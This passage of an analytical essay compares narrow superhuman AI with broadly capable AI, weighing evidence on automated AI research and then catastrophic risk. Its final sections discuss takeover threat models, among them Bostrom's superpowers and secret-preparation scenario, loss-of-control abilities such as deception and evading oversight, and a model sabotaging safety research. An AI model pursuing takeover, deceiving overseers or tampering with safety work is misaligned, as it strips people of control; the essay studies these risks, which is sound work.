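This works when αβ is below 1. With α = β = 0.5, *p* is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, so growth is quadratic. When αβ equals 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, *W* and *T* become infinite in a finite time, which no real system could do, so the equations must stop applying before then. In the table, *a* and *b* are 1, and *W* and *T* both start at 1:

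| α and β | Type of growth | *W* at *t* = 0.9 | *W* at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect on each other) | Linear | 1.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | About 22,000 |
| 2 | Infinite at *t* = 1 | 10 | – |

The first three cases look much alike at *t* = 0.9, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which one we were in. The product of the exponents also matters more than either one alone. If width helps height but height does nothing for width, α is 0 and there is no loop. With β = 0.5, height then grows as *t*^1.5 and width only as *t*. If AlphaEvolve's use of general knowledge were typical but deep results still transferred poorly to other fields, that poor transfer would limit the whole system.

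The model leaves out compute costs, experiments and diminishing returns within each ability, any of which could slow growth. For instance, if clinical trials produced a fixed number of results per year, medical knowledge would grow linearly however clever the system became. Diminishing returns can also change the type of growth. In the exponential case, if discoveries get harder to make, so that each rate is divided by the square root of the ability already reached, growth becomes quadratic.

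Nobody has measured the exponents, and it isn't clear how anyone could, because width and height have no natural units. If a chess program gains 400 Elo points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each year. The evidence from AlphaEvolve and from distillation suggests that α and β are above zero in some fields, but we can't tell from it whether their product is close to 1.

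### Many specialists under a coordinator

The same abilities could instead be divided among many systems, as in the "Tall Phalanx" from the LessWrong thread. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one domain. They argue that language models reason deeply only in subjects that already have precise abstractions, such as mathematics and programming. For other subjects, they would first build the abstractions explicitly, for example as a knowledge graph (a network of facts and the relations between them). Software could then use the graph to generate multi-step reasoning problems for training a model of perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters.

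A small general model would coordinate the specialists. To evaluate a new drug, it would send the chemistry to a biochemistry model and the regulations to a legal model, then have them reconcile their findings. Only the relevant models would run, which would save energy, and an organisation could replace one specialist without retraining the rest. Belova and colleagues think that such a society of models could approach the breadth of AGI as it added specialists, and that one giant general model would then be unnecessary.

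Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had proposed a related architecture in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In this architecture, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each provide a bounded service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can extend itself to new tasks. It can be superintelligent as a whole even if no single system has general abilities. Both of Cotton-Barratt's loops could run in such a collection, with one service making discoveries, another training models on them and a third improving the training methods.

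Belova and colleagues' proposal depends on specialists being better than general models in their own fields, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared a general model with specialists built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The general model usually did better in every field, and the specialists were not much better in their own fields than in others. A coordinator gains nothing by routing questions to specialists like these. Belova and colleagues might reply that these specialists learned from ordinary text rather than explicit abstractions. Learning from explicit abstractions is the part of their proposal that most needs testing.

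### Does routing give the same insight as one mind?

A coordinator can easily route a question if it knows which fields the answer needs. Swanson's discoveries were valuable because nobody knew which fields to connect. A coordinator asked how to treat Raynaud's disease would probably consult a specialist in blood vessels, who would know about the thick blood but have no particular reason to ask about fish oil. One mind that knew both literatures could notice the connection without anyone asking the right question.

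It might not notice, though, just as Tsimerman missed the unit distance construction. A society of machines can make up for poor routing by having every specialist talk to every other, since a hundred specialists form only 4,950 pairs. Each specialist could also send all the others a request, such as for a safe way to make blood less viscous, and any of them could answer. Companies' open contests for scientific problems worked in much the same way.

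Broadcasting works when a specialist can state the need in terms that outsiders understand. Sourbut's comment on Cotton-Barratt's essay similarly argued that the abilities in the knowledge production loop don't have to be in the same mind, since human organisations produce more knowledge than individuals do, but they have to fit one another. A physicist with excellent taste in physics problems usually can't help a biology laboratory much without first developing taste in biology. Specialists would therefore need some breadth of their own, and the more they needed, the more the society would resemble a group of generalists.

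Few experiments compare the two arrangements directly. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) gave a Llama model small add-on modules, each trained for one field, and let the model choose between them. On 100 questions that matched the modules' fields, routing each question to the right module worked better than using the plain model. Reasoning in several steps helped most when a question had to be broken into parts, but could do worse than routing when it didn't. Each question belonged to a single field, so the test didn't measure whether the modules can combine their knowledge.

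Other studies compare a single AI agent with a team, and their results differ:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Office work in business software | A planner and an executor helped weaker models a little; a single agent remained competitive and cheaper |
| Epilepsy care | The team did better with the largest model (82.5 to 79.9 on average) and worse with a 14-billion-parameter one (43.9 to 51.3) |
| Grading essays | The team scored slightly higher overall and was better at spotting very weak essays, but cost four times as much |

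In the office study, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the team helped most on tasks with many dependent steps, which suggests that it mainly made up for the model's difficulty with complex plans. The epilepsy study, *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), found that small models struggled to set up useful specialists and write their instructions. Both explanations could be right if a model needs a certain level of skill to manage a team but no longer needs a team above some higher level. The essay study, *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), found that a single grader did at least as well on average essays.

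These teams are poor models of a society of superhuman specialists. In the office study, the planner and the executor were the same model, and in the epilepsy study the specialists differed mainly in their instructions. No member knew a field that the others didn't, so dividing the work could organise their thinking but not combine separate bodies of knowledge. Research on routing has a similar gap. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) notes that many studies of AI teams compare them mainly with a single agent rather than with other ways of delegating the work.

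Wang and colleagues' results are the most relevant to the single-network side of the comparison. Their students each held two skills in one network but combined them poorly, so putting knowledge in one place evidently isn't enough to combine it well. However, Wang and colleagues did not test a team of the teachers, which might have done better or worse than the student.

Large models also blur the distinction between one mind and many. DeepSeek-V4's larger version contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%, for each token. These experts aren't specialists in the human sense. In the first few layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts according to which token it is, whatever the subject. The experts also share one stream of internal data, so a result from one can affect all the later ones without being put into words.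 A society whose members communicate through written questions and answers can share much less information.

A fair test would train a set of specialists and a single combined model from the same pretrained model, on the same data. Both would get equal computing power, the specialists could exchange unlimited messages, and the problems would need knowledge from two fields. Past discoveries could supply the problems if the training data predated them. For example, a system trained only on text from 1985 or earlier could try to find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

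## Would superhuman skill at AI research spread to other fields?

AI research is the one field in which a tall system could produce wide ones. A superhuman AI researcher could design new models that could learn chemistry, law or anything else, so extreme skill in this field might lead to superhuman skill in all the others. Playing chess, by contrast, does not make a superhuman chess program any better at chemistry.

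### The argument from automated AI research

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI becomes able to replace the best programmers, then the best AI researchers, and finally becomes generally superintelligent. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay that disputes the argument, quotes the scenario's forecast that fully automated coding would lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Reed attributes a similar view to Dario Amodei, who expects progress in AI research to make other abilities almost trivial to acquire. In his view, biology could then make 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade.

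The shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies train models to write code and do AI research, where they can check many of the results automatically.
2. The models become good enough to do all of the research, and the companies run many copies of them.
3. Each generation designs a better one, so progress accelerates.
4. The improvements include better ways of learning, so later models need much less data to master a new subject.
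5. These fast learners overtake people in every other field.

Kokotajlo repeated most of these steps in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. After that, he expected limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly, so that AIs could learn from any kind of experience.

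Step 4 extends the argument from AI research to everything else by assuming that a better way to learn one subject is a better way to learn others. There is some precedent for this. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. It turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. Training models to reason began with school mathematics and simple programming problems, and now helps in many other fields.

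Patel also argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. It can use a method without knowing why it works. Patel repeats AI researcher Sholto Douglas's claim that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its main ingredient was already well known. If that's right, AI research contains discoveries like the unit distance construction that a persistent system with broad knowledge could find.

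A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work of building general AI lies in defining scores that models can't game. Patel suggested several measures of general progress:

- how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training;
- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen;
- how many open mathematics problems it solves;
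- how quickly a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

Some of these measures are more useful than others. Researchers can measure prediction after every small change, but they would learn almost nothing from the relativity test until a model was close to passing it. But prediction is the measure least like doing a job, and Reed's objection starts from this point.

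### Reed's objection

Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed thinks that AI researchers sealed inside a data centre would keep raising their models' test scores and would seem to be approaching superintelligence, while the models' ability in the outside world lagged behind.

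Reed first claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, Reed cites the uneven abilities of current models and the way companies fill the gaps. Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, says one engineer spends about a week building each environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily, companies wouldn't need to buy a separate environment for each failure.

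The training experiments described earlier support part of this. Models needed direct practice at logic puzzles and table reading, but training in mathematics, science or coding often improved performance in the others. Buying environments may also be the cheapest way to improve a model today. Automation would speed up the process even if failures had to be corrected one at a time. An AI that built each environment in an hour could correct 40 failures in a 40-hour week instead of one, provided that someone or something had noticed them.

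Reed next claims that companies lack the data for this practice, because most work leaves behind descriptions of it but no record of the steps. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is different because the text is the work, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. No comparable archive exists for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group.

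This seems largely right for public text, but companies can get data in other ways. Reed grants that an AI company can learn some legal, marketing and communications work by observing its own staff. It could even build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed counts this as another form of contact with the economy and expects it to be slow and expensive.

### How much practice would a better learner need?

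An obvious objection to Reed is that people don't need millions of examples, so a better learning method might not either. Reed answers that greater efficiency can't help when there is no relevant data.

Suppose a model needs a million examples to learn a task, and a new method cuts this to a thousand. The model would become competent in a field with a thousand usable records, but it would not improve in a field with none. The premise therefore depends on how many fields have no data, and many have at least a little, such as court transcripts, recordings of operations or company accounts. People also do well at things they have never practised by drawing on related experience, as a diplomat might when first negotiating with a particular armed group.

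A fast learner could also get its practice after it is deployed. If a task takes a person 10,000 hours to master, a hundred copies of a model that learned at the human rate could collect that much experience in 100 hours, as long as they could pool what they learned and enough people let them try. The model would still need practice, but this might not take long in fields with quick feedback. It would take much longer where each result takes years, as in many clinical trials.

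Reed doubts that the data centre could produce such a learner. To tell which of two learning methods is better, researchers need a varied set of real problems to try them on, as evolution had. Patel's unfamiliar video games are a partial answer. There are thousands of them with very different rules, and researchers can keep some back for testing. But games respond at once and show clearly who has won. A method chosen for its success at games might do badly in a field where feedback is late or ambiguous. So automated researchers could probably develop fast learners for fields that resemble their tests, but would have trouble knowing how well those learners did elsewhere.

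Reed and Patel draw different conclusions from similar evidence about past progress. Reed cites analyses by Anson Ho and Beren Millidge which suggest that models have become more efficient to train mostly because of better data, with algorithms contributing less. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and also found that the data explained more of the improvement. Reed concludes that companies need data they don't have. Patel replies that the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which took no expertise in the subjects the text was about.

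Patel's finding weakens the idea that every improvement in data needs a specialist. It applies less to Reed's hardest cases, because filtering can only select from existing records.

### Can simulation supply the practice?

Self-play gave AlphaZero all the practice it needed, but Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice won't work for most skills.

A system without access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. SWE-bench tests models on fixing problems in real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept. Software is easy to test, so the error could be larger for skills such as running a restaurant or winning an election.

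The other reason, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy and sell, so much of the information a business needs doesn't exist until the business enters the market. Reed compares this to preparing for the board game Twilight Imperium. Reed spends weeks alone planning each game, and the plans are useless within minutes because the other players do something unexpected.

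The SWE-bench result is good evidence that scores can overstate usefulness. Yet by the same figures, maintainers would accept more than half of the passing solutions, so a flawed grader can still reward real skill. The Hayekian argument may set too high a standard, because human managers lack the missing information too. To be superhuman at business, a machine would only have to predict customers better than its rivals do. Many of those rivals have spent decades dealing with customers, though, and a machine with no direct experience of them would have to make up for that.

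Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields must wait until AI companies deploy their models throughout the economy. The premises support only a weaker claim, that superhuman skill would spread quickly from AI research to fields with plenty of data or fast feedback, and more slowly to the rest. Deployment also doesn't have to wait until AI research is automated. Companies already sell their models to businesses and can collect data from willing customers while the research continues.

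*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a measure that would distinguish the two views. It supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year. On the view in *AI 2027*, the number should soon be very large. If Reed is right, it should stay low until the AI systems have spent time working with laboratories and factories.

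### How good is AI at AI research?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take people four hours has a four-hour horizon, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

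The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was as high as 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. In METR's original data from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold each year.

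The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

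Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

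Models' judgement seems to lag well behind their problem-solving. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. So even within AI research, models are much better at solving problems than at choosing them, and step 2 of the argument requires both.

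Work inside AI companies appears to be harder for models than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In Naam's most extreme comparison, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some of this gap may come from impossible requests, an objection Naam considers. If more than a fifth of real tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80%.

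AI has made less visible progress in public AI research contests than in mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* covers nanoGPT, a competition to train a language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but only five contributions came from AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the speedup. However, AI holds the accepted record in a similar contest for image recognition, having cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. These public results may understate what AI can do, because at least one company, Anthropic, limits how much its public models help with developing frontier models.

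### Reports from inside the companies

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about automation, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

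METR later spent three months examining Anthropic with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main result, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

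METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but readers can't check much of it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. A naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year.

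OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining: it published scores for how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of data kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Patel proposes this as one measure of general progress. But the data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the scores show faster progress only at predicting code. Prediction may not have improved as much for medicine or law.

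According to Naam, OpenAI's data on real work show that the length of internal tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

Google has begun to publish similar data, but Anthropic has released less detail, so readers can't make the same comparison for Claude. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose that companies track its extent and effects directly.

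### Weak links

Even unlimited skill at one task may add little if other tasks hold up the result. The economist Charles I. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Suppose a project has ten one-hour steps that must be done in order. If a machine makes one step instantaneous, the project takes nine hours instead of ten, so the team can finish 11% more projects in the same time. If it makes nine steps instantaneous, the project takes one hour, and output rises tenfold.

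This is the harmonic mean. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the levels of skill at ten equally weighted tasks, then

output = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

When every skill is 1, output is 1. An unlimited skill makes its fraction zero, which gives 10/9, or 1.11, for one such skill and 10/1 for nine. The gains come late:

| Tasks with unlimited skill | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2 |
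| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | Unlimited |

On these assumptions, a system that improved all ten skills by only 12% would add more to output than a system with unlimited skill at one task. This result favours breadth over depth, but it depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If output were the ordinary average of the ten skills, unlimited skill at one would make output unlimited. If output equalled the lowest of the ten, even nine unlimited skills would add nothing. The harmonic mean lies between these extremes, and the right formula surely differs between industries.

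The same reasoning applies within AI research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount, though some colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output. A reader of Kwa's analysis reported that their product development team could test more ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

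Weak links are a serious objection to the idea that a superhuman AI researcher would immediately transform the economy, but a weaker one to the argument in *AI 2027*. The worked example holds the other nine skills fixed, while the purpose of automating AI research is to build systems that improve them. If those systems reached unlimited skill at every task, no weak link would remain. But if Reed is right that several of the skills need years of practice in the world, output would stay near the top rows of the table for a long time.

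### Patel and Erdil on timing

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will then equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. The results in mathematics did much to change his mind. He admits that they skewed towards problems with checkable answers, but he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems.

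Erdil is less convinced. In a discussion with Patel and Kokotajlo two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is not directly comparable with Patel's 2030 because an AI could equal every expert before companies had the robots to automate every job.

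The disagreement is mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power stays fixed, as does the supply of data other than what the models generate. Better AIs use these resources more efficiently to build better AIs, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Erdil describes this as something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal speed, and thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to make it likely.

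A 20-fold speedup is far more than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. Research can run 20 times faster only if the parts that AI can't speed up take no more than 5% of the original time. If waiting for experiments takes 20%, research can run at most five times faster. Better researchers might shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments, so they need fewer. Patel and Kokotajlo's forecasts depend on this effect being large, and the published evidence does not yet show how large it is.

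More data may not settle the disagreement soon. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that experts who disagree about acceleration also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data can seem to support either view.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Measuring how much practice a model needs with each new game could help answer this question. If it needed thousands of hours, that would support Reed's view that skill comes from practice. If it needed only an evening, as a good human player might, that would be evidence that the fast learner in step 4 was arriving, at least for problems with clear rules and quick feedback.

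## Which shape poses the greater catastrophic risk?

If a tall system that is superhuman at AI research could quickly build systems that excel at everything else, it would soon pose the risks of both shapes. If skill in one field spreads slowly to others, as Reed expects, people may live for years with machines that are far ahead in some fields and ordinary in others. It would then matter greatly whether a machine needs one ability or many to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity, brings down civilisation or permanently takes control away from people.

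### Savants

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks one superhuman ability is enough to cause a catastrophe. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) defines a savant as any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. Protein-folding predictors and pocket calculators both qualify. This definition is close to that of a tall superintelligence, except that a savant's field can be trivial.

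Sotos divides every threat into a central system, which makes the decisions, and the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks and words. An intelligence with no peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, while an asteroid, which has no intelligence, can destroy a civilisation. Joseph Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

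On this account, people working with savants can already control some of the most dangerous peripheral systems, and a superintelligence would only join the list of those who can. Sotos puts this into a formula. If *N* people or machines are each able to end civilisation, and each independently has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ny*)

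Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.69 / (*N* × *P*) years. In Sotos's examples, *P* is one in a million. Adding one more entity with the same *P* then makes very little difference. Sotos also considers a far more murderous superintelligence, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and counts it as 50,000 extra people. The last column applies the formula to that case:

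| People able to end civilisation | Median survival | Time lost by adding one entity with the same *P* | Median survival with the murderous superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | About 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Less than 7 hours | About 9 years |
| 180,000 | Just under 4 years | About 11 minutes | About 3 years |

So superintelligence is unimportant in this model only if it is about as dangerous as a person, or if people are already extremely dangerous. Sotos believes people are already that dangerous. The figure of 180,000 is a rough proxy based on the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had posed a one-in-a-million annual risk since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival is some evidence that *N* or *P*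 is lower. Sotos admits that the estimates are speculative.

The model also assumes that a superintelligence would leave everyone else's *N* and *P* unchanged. A helpful one might reduce both by strengthening defences. One that anyone could consult might raise *N* enormously. Sotos does allow for a rise in *N* from savants, which he expects to put dangerous biotechnology within reach of more people.

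Sotos argues that savant software for biotechnology must exist before superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology along with everything else. That reasoning shows only that the skill can't arrive later than superintelligence. The skill could first appear in a general model that is also good at many other things, and then there might never be a separate savant.

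His practical advice, to secure laboratories, weapons and networks, depends less on these assumptions because it helps against a malicious person, a savant's owner or a superintelligence. It may work even against a much cleverer opponent, since a plan that needs physical equipment takes time to carry out, which people could use to stop it.

### Which fields are strategic?

Yampolskiy (2020) also makes the case for height in *Human ≠ AGI*, writing that an AI need not be general to be dangerous and that superiority "in a few strategic domains" is enough. The paper is mainly about whether human intelligence is general, and Yampolskiy neither lists the domains nor argues for the claim at length.

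Readers discussed some candidates under *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book. One feared an AI that could beat the world at finance or war, because it would work inside an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or an army, and people might not stop it in time. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader own everything. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, since it would know how to act in the physical world.

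The reply about stock markets suggests that a field is strategic if success in it survives other people's attempts to undo it. A trading fortune has value only while other people honour the trades. Stolen data remains useful after the owner discovers the theft, and a released pathogen keeps spreading. By this test, computer security and biology are more strategic than finance, and chess isn't strategic at all.

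### Taking and keeping power

Destroying something is usually easier than ruling it. A system that wanted control would have to plan around opponents, win people over, protect itself, keep power stations and factories running, and recover when something unexpected happened. Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, covers most of these tasks:

| Superpower | What it would be for |
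|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the system's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

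Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so a machine that was merely better than the best human hacker would not have the hacking superpower.

Breadth might matter because of the weak-link problem. Suppose a takeover has six steps, one for each superpower, and all of them must succeed. A wide system with an 80% chance at each step would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8^6). A tall system with a 99% chance at hacking and a 30% chance at each of the other steps would succeed about 0.2% of the time (0.99 × 0.3^5). But a tall system might choose a plan that avoids its weaknesses, and it might also be able to correct them.

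Bostrom expects an AI that excels in one field to use that skill to gain others. An AI with strong AI research skills, for example, could build its own social skills. Commenters on a summary of his argument suggested that a superb manipulator could also persuade human researchers to improve it, and that a superb hacker or entrepreneur could get the money to pay them. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system improves itself until it perhaps has all six superpowers, then prepares in secret before acting openly. Depth in one field is therefore enough to start the process, but the system is wide by the time it acts openly.

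Each of these conversions takes time and risks discovery. A system that steals enough money by hacking to hire a research team also gives banks and police a reason to look for it. The conversions are most plausible when the system's first superpower exceeds everyone else's combined ability, and much less plausible when the system is only somewhat better than the best specialist.

Bostrom also thinks that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he assumes that the agent is wise and patient and has no opponents, so his claim is little evidence about whether such an agent could defeat its opponents in the first place.

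The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that slightly better brains made humans dominant. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. One reader in the discussion added that human abilities have grown enormously over the last 20,000 years, with little change in intelligence, because people accumulated knowledge. If accumulated knowledge explains most of human power, a wide system has much of what it needs to become powerful. Another reader pointed out, however, that people had already spread over most of the planet in the Stone Age, which chimpanzees never did.

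More recent assessments also emphasise combinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, lists seven abilities relevant to loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it except at extreme cost:

- acting autonomously towards long-term goals;
- deception;
- working out what people believe and want;
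- awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- copying itself and adapting to new circumstances.

Experts disagree about which of these capabilities a system would need and at what level. Most of the capabilities concern dealing with people and their safeguards, so a machine that far surpassed every chemist could lack them all. In February 2026 the review concluded that systems at the time could not combine them reliably over long periods in the real world. Part of that conclusion soon became outdated, because the time horizons METR measures grew so fast during the year.

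### Misuse and a system's own aims

The two cases partly concern different dangers. In misuse, a person with a harmful aim uses the AI as a tool. In loss of control, the AI acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend.

A person who misuses a tall system can make up for its weaknesses. Sotos illustrates this with a combined profile that is at least human in every domain and superhuman where the savant is. In the invented profile from the first section, a user who scored 60 in every field would raise the tall system's four scores from 5 to 60 and leave its 300 in field A unchanged. So for a skilled group, the system's depth in its best field matters most. An unskilled person has less to contribute and would gain more from breadth, because a wide system could explain all the other parts of the job.

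A system acting on its own aims has no such partner, unless it deceives or persuades one. AlphaZero is not a threat, because its only output is moves in a game. A system that pursued a goal in the outside world would need to know about that world and act in many parts of it, which favours breadth.

An important exception is that people may give a system access it couldn't have won for itself. Anthropic analyses the risk that a model used inside an organisation could make a later disaster more likely by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Such a model would need the organisation's trust, skill at its assigned work and some ability to hide what it did, but not the ability to run an economy or win a war.

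Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, assesses the risk from the model's own misbehaviour separately from the risk of misuse. Anthropic judged this risk very low but higher than for earlier models. By essentially all its measures, Mythos Preview came closer to behaving as intended than any other model the company had trained, but its skill made the rare exceptions more worrying. Greater ability can therefore raise this risk even if misbehaviour becomes less common.

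### Access and the ceiling of harm in biology

Biological weapons are the standard example of breadth and height adding different kinds of danger. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, compared language models with what he called biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other biological agents. He expected language models mainly to give more people access to existing capabilities, and design tools mainly to raise the ceiling of harm, the worst that a sophisticated group could do:

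| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| With design tools | The ceiling of harm rises for a few | More people can reach the higher ceiling |

Language models widen access largely because their knowledge is broad. They can combine knowledge from many disciplines, explain it to a beginner and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about. In the past, a weapons programme needed a large team of specialists, and Sandbrink thinks the difficulty of coordinating such teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

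In Sotos's formula, wider access increases *N*. The ceiling determines who counts towards *N*, because people with access to a weapon count only if it could end civilisation. Neither effect is enough without the other, and Sandbrink was most concerned about the two together, though he called most of these risks speculative.

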